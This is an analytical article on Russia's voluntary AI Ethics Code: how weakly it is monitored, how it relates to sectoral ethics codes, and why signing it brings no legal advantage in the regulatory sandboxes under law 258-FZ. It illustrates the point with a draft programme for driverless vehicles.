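According to a more recent headline on the Code's website, the ministry "hosted a meeting of the Committee on AI Ethics". The item is undated, but its position on the page places it between September 2025 and April 2026. The headline may refer to the Code's Commission, but the website normally calls that body a "Commission", and Russia's Commission for UNESCO has its own AI committee, whose executive secretary sat on the Code's first Commission.

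The ministry has used the Code at these diplomatic events to present Russia as having its own approach to AI ethics. None of the events concerned the AI systems the ministry itself uses.

### Monitoring

A Commission working group sets criteria for signatories' compliance and assesses them against those criteria. Andrey Kuleshov of the non-profit Center for Global IT Cooperation heads the group. Its other members come from Sberbank, the software company Naumen, the Skolkovo Foundation, the Internet Development Institute and Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Nearly all of these organisations are signatories themselves, so the assessment is no more independent than peer review.

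The Commission's regulations bar it from considering how state authorities carry out the Code. A ministry's ethics officer could report a breach, but the Commission would have no mandate to pursue it.

The lists are consistent with this. Every public body that had signed by November 2023 or was listed in March 2024 was still on the register in March 2025, so the Commission had removed none of them. No headline on the Code's events page mentions an assessment or removal of any signatory, public or private.

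Stricter checks have been under discussion for some time. Pankova reports that S. A. Zakharova called certification for safety, trust and ethics the "next stage" and said it would be partly voluntary and partly mandatory. A mandatory scheme would need a legal basis outside the Code, which provides only for voluntary certification.

### Public bodies with codes of their own

The Health Ministry, which is not on the register, published its own code of ethics for AI in healthcare on 13 December 2024. According to NovaMedica's *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024), the ministry wrote the code with its senior specialist advisers and other experts, and an interdepartmental working group on AI in medicine approved it. The code's principles include patient safety, data confidentiality and limited autonomy for AI systems. Russia had already registered 38 medical products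 that use AI.

The Alliance also has a healthcare code, based on the national one, and held a signing ceremony for it on 25 April 2025. Russian hospitals and medical software firms therefore have two healthcare codes to consult besides the national Code. The ministry's code probably has more influence on hospitals than the Alliance's, since many hospitals answer to the ministry.

The Bank of Russia has taken the same course with a code of ethics for AI in the financial market, set out in an information letter to financial organisations. It based the code on a review of how firms develop and use AI. The code is non-binding, and banks join by signing a memorandum. It recommends that firms tell customers about the use of AI and its risks, and in some cases let them opt out of dealing with it. NewsProm (2026) reported that VTB, which had signed the national Code by November 2023, was among the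 large banks that joined the central bank's code in August 2026.

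## Does joining the Code bring legal exemptions or state support?

Joining the Code does not exempt anyone from any law. The Ministry of Economic Development, which backed the Code's drafting, runs a scheme that exempts companies from particular rules, but companies enter it by a separate legal route, and the law behind it gives signatories no advantage. The Code suggests that signatories might get support, but the Ministry's 2021 criteria for supporting AI projects give them no advantage either.

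### "May be taken into account"

Under clause 2.1 of Section 2 in the Russian text, joining the Code and following it "may be taken into account" in granting support measures or in other dealings with or between AI actors.

The clause is permissive and very broad. It doesn't define support measures or say who should grant them. A ministry choosing between grant applicants could consult the register of signatories, and so could a bank choosing a software supplier. The bank could favour signatories even without the clause, but the ministry has to spend public money under the rules of the grant programme, which a voluntary document can't amend.

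The clause also does not bind the ministries that have signed the Code, because it only gives permission. Clause 4.2 of Section I comes closer to a duty, since under it AI actors "must" encourage safe and ethical AI, with national priorities in mind. A ministry might cite this to justify favouring signatories, but it could just as well back a safe product from a company that never signed.

The clause is also difficult to apply in practice because it refers to following the Code as well as joining it, and the register lists only who has joined. An official who wanted to reward good conduct would have to assess that conduct themselves.

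### How an experimental legal regime works

Russia lifts rules through experimental legal regimes, often called regulatory sandboxes. Federal Law 258-FZ of 31 July 2020 created them and took effect on 28 January 2021. By the time the law took effect, eight projects had been chosen for the first regimes, including self-driving cars, drone freight and automated hotels, according to *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*.

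The law covers eight fields, including medicine, transport, farming and finance, and the government can add more. Companies, sole traders and public bodies can apply. A company is ineligible if it is foreign or bankrupt, has large tax debts, or is at least half owned by offshore firms. It must also show that existing rules make its innovation impossible or much harder, and assess the risks to people, property and the state.

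Under the July 2021 version of the law, an application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant sends the Ministry of Economic Development a proposal and a draft programme. The Ministry has 15 working days to check that the applicant qualifies.
2. The Ministry asks for opinions from the regulator in the field, a body representing business and, if the regime is for a single region, that region's government. They have 25 working days to reply.
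3. The Ministry writes its own opinion and sends the proposal to the cabinet, unless it, the regulator and the regional government all object. A coordinating body tries to settle disagreements.
4. The government approves the regime and its programme by decree. In finance, the Bank of Russia decides.

The programme matters most to the applicant because it lists the provisions that will not apply and any duties that replace them. It can set aside part of a federal law only where that law expressly allows it, so parliament passed a companion law in July 2021 that amended individual statutes. Some areas are excluded, including state secrets and the security of critical information infrastructure. Being in a regime does not entitle participants to tax breaks.

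A regime lasts up to three years. The Ministry monitors it together with the regulator and the business body, and when it ends they advise whether its special rules should become general ones. The Ministry can expel a participant that breaches the programme more than twice in a year, or commits more than one gross breach. The participant can challenge the expulsion in court.

Moscow had started its own AI experiment on 1 July 2020, almost seven months before the federal law took effect. A legal article on the experiment, *Экспериментальное правовое регулирование в сфере искусственного интеллекта в России* (2024), defends its changes to the rules on personal data as part of a move to a "data economy". The article also concludes that people's concerns and prejudices cancel out much of the benefit of AI and probably need separate attention. An ethics code might help address them, but the experiment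 began 15 months before anyone signed the Code, so the experiment's original rules cannot have rewarded signing.

### The 2024 amendments on harm

The original federal law made participants pay for harm they caused, even when they had acted lawfully. Insurance was compulsory only if the programme required it. Since 5 January 2025, Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 has required every programme to include liability insurance for participating businesses, including cover for harm from AI, according to a legal notice on the Odessky district's website. The government must also report to parliament on the regimes every year.

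If an AI system harms a person or damages property during an experiment, the amendments require the regulator to form a commission, separate from the Code's Commission, to establish how it happened, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). The Ministry of Economic Development can suspend the participant based on the commission's findings, as www1.ru reported when the Ministry published the draft rules in September 2024.

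Zuykov (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that the amendments made more people liable for harm caused in a regime. They also relaxed some conditions for entering one. Applicants no longer need a clean criminal record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*.

### Where the Code could have come in

The rules in 258-FZ on applying, approval and expulsion do not mention an ethics code. The July 2021 version predates the Code, which was signed that October, but it also has no general ethical test that signing might help an applicant pass. To join an existing regime, a company must meet the law's general conditions and submit the right paperwork, and signing the Code counts towards neither.

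The law does leave one opening, because a programme may set extra requirements for its participants. The government could therefore make signing the Code, or complying with it, a condition of entry. That condition would bind participants, and the Ministry could enforce it. However, a draft programme for driverless vehicles, which the Ministry circulated to other authorities, requires participants only to meet the general conditions in the law.

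The Ministry's 2021 criteria for AI projects, approved by its Order 392, do not help signatories either. They determine whether a project counts as AI for state support under the National AI Strategy. ICT.Moscow's *Russian Officials Defined AI Projects for Government Support Program* (2021) describes a purely technical test. A project must imitate human cognitive functions, involve at least one AI technology such as computer vision or speech recognition, and focus on specialised software, hardware, tools or data. The criteria come with a list of around 60 technological tasks. They too predate the Code, by nearly three months.

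Organisers set the terms of each grant competition, so they could still favour signatories and cite clause 2.1 as justification. But the government's stated priorities are different. Presidential instructions listed on the portal page at update-aigovru.delion.ru provide for tax incentives for businesses that adopt advanced domestic technology.

The Code and the experiments are connected through the Ministry of Economic Development, which supported the Code and administers the experiments, and through the 2020 Concept, which favoured both approaches. The portal page presents both in separate sections that don't refer to each other. According to the page, there are 11 experimental regimes for AI, all in driverless transport and healthcare.

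The participants overlap too. The draft programme names a Gazprom Neft subsidiary, Sber Automotive Technologies, the electronics firm StarLine, and Yandex's testing company. Three of the four belong to groups that were in the AI Alliance when it led the drafting of the Code. The dates suggest that their inclusion is not a reward for signing, because the draft gives credit for safety checks passed in an earlier road experiment, which the government authorised in November 2018, three years before the Code. Large technology companies have the money to test driverless cars and a motive to shape ethical rules, which is enough to explain the overlap.

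### Driverless vehicles: two sets of duties

The Ministry also drafted Russia's 2022 regime for driverless vehicles, according to Digital Economy (2022), which hosted discussions of the draft. Yandex was the regime's only participant. ICT.Moscow's *Government Approves the Program for the Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Sandbox* (2022) reported that cars would run with a test driver in Moscow's Yasenevo district and in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea, and without one in the technology centres of Innopolis and Skolkovo.

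By March 2025 the cars had made more than 100,000 trips and covered over 8 million kilometres, according to a digest of transport regulation from Moscow Polytech (2025). These totals don't measure safety. The government then extended the regime to 1 April 2028, a longer extension than the one year the law originally allowed. It planned to use the results in drafting a federal law on driverless vehicles.

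The broader draft programme covers freight and passengers in some 40 regions, though the government may have changed it before adopting any final version. It would exempt participants from parts of the laws on road safety, vehicle inspection and compulsory motor insurance. They could also carry passengers without a taxi permit or the usual trip paperwork. In return, an accredited laboratory would have to test the vehicles, but it would test only one, chosen at random, from each batch of up to 150.

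A car with nobody at the wheel would start work in three stages. In the first, one remote operator would watch each car for at least 100 hours while another employee observed it directly. In the second, the operator would watch alone for at least another 100 hours. In the third, one operator could supervise several cars. Each move to the next stage would require 100 hours without an accident caused by the system breaking traffic rules.

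The Code has something on most of the same subjects, in far more general terms.

| Subject | Draft driverless programme | AI Ethics Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | At least 10 million roubles of liability insurance per vehicle | No use of AI to cause harm |
| Oversight | Staged supervision by a remote operator | Human oversight suited to the system's purpose |
| Records | Tamper-proof sensor data and video; footage to the police after an accident | Logs, as one example of oversight |
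| Notice | A sign on every vehicle; a contact number on cars without a test driver | Telling users about AI where rights or critical areas of life are at stake |
| Responsibility | Operators and company heads answer for specified failures | A person or legal entity always answers for the results |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the regime | Removal from the register |

If the government adopted the draft, the duties in the middle column would be enforceable. A company that let its insurance lapse could lose the right to run its cars, and therefore its business. If it ignored the right-hand column, the most it could lose is its place on a list, unless its conduct also broke a law.

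The Commission has issued guidance on this subject, a recommendation called "The Trolley Problem: Self-Driving Cars". AI Alliance Russia lists its first version, apparently from around August 2023. The title refers to a thought experiment in which someone must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill several people and diverting it so that it kills one. Like the Code, the guidance is not binding.

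It takes up a question that the draft programme's technical requirements leave open. They require a car to respond safely to other road users' mistakes and to minimise the consequences, but they don't rank one possible victim above another. Clause 3.2 of the Code makes the problem harder because it says AI actors should not leave "responsible moral choice" to a machine. There is no time to consult a person just before a crash, so for the clause to have any effect here, the designers have to make the choice in advance and answer for it.

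### Is a voluntary code enough where rules have been lifted?

There is a reasonable case for using ethics codes and regulatory experiments together. Legislators set up an experiment because they don't yet know which rules a technology needs, and a programme written before the first trip will miss some problems. A code can offer guidance on those problems, and the Commission can revise its advice without waiting for a government decree. The experiment could test whether the advice works on a real road, and legislators could put the useful parts into the eventual law.

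The law on experimental regimes requires participants to report on their results, and the Ministry to consult experts and the public about them, but neither requirement gives the Code's Commission a role. If a driverless car exposed a flaw in the guidance on trolley problems, the Commission might hear of it from its members at Yandex or Sberbank, but it would have no right to the data.

The Code offers little protection where legal rules have been relaxed, but participants must still follow the law. It bars regimes from restricting constitutional rights, keeps departures from ordinary rules to a minimum and preserves the duty to pay for harm. Since 2025 it has also required insurance. People hurt by a driverless car would rely on these provisions, which do not depend on the Code.

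Consent is the weaker point. A passenger who uses the service after being told about the experiment legally accepts its special rules, but a pedestrian crossing the same street has not agreed to them. The law entitles these bystanders to notice if the experiment may affect their rights, for example through signs at the entrance to the test area, though a sign gives them little choice. They can complain, but the complaint goes first to the company running the experiment.

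The Code could help here because it recommends assessing AI's effects on society as well as on users. For this recommendation to take effect, the government would have to write specific duties from the Code into a programme, such as an independent assessment of the risks to bystanders. The Ministry of Economic Development is well placed to propose this because it drafts the programmes and has signed the Code.
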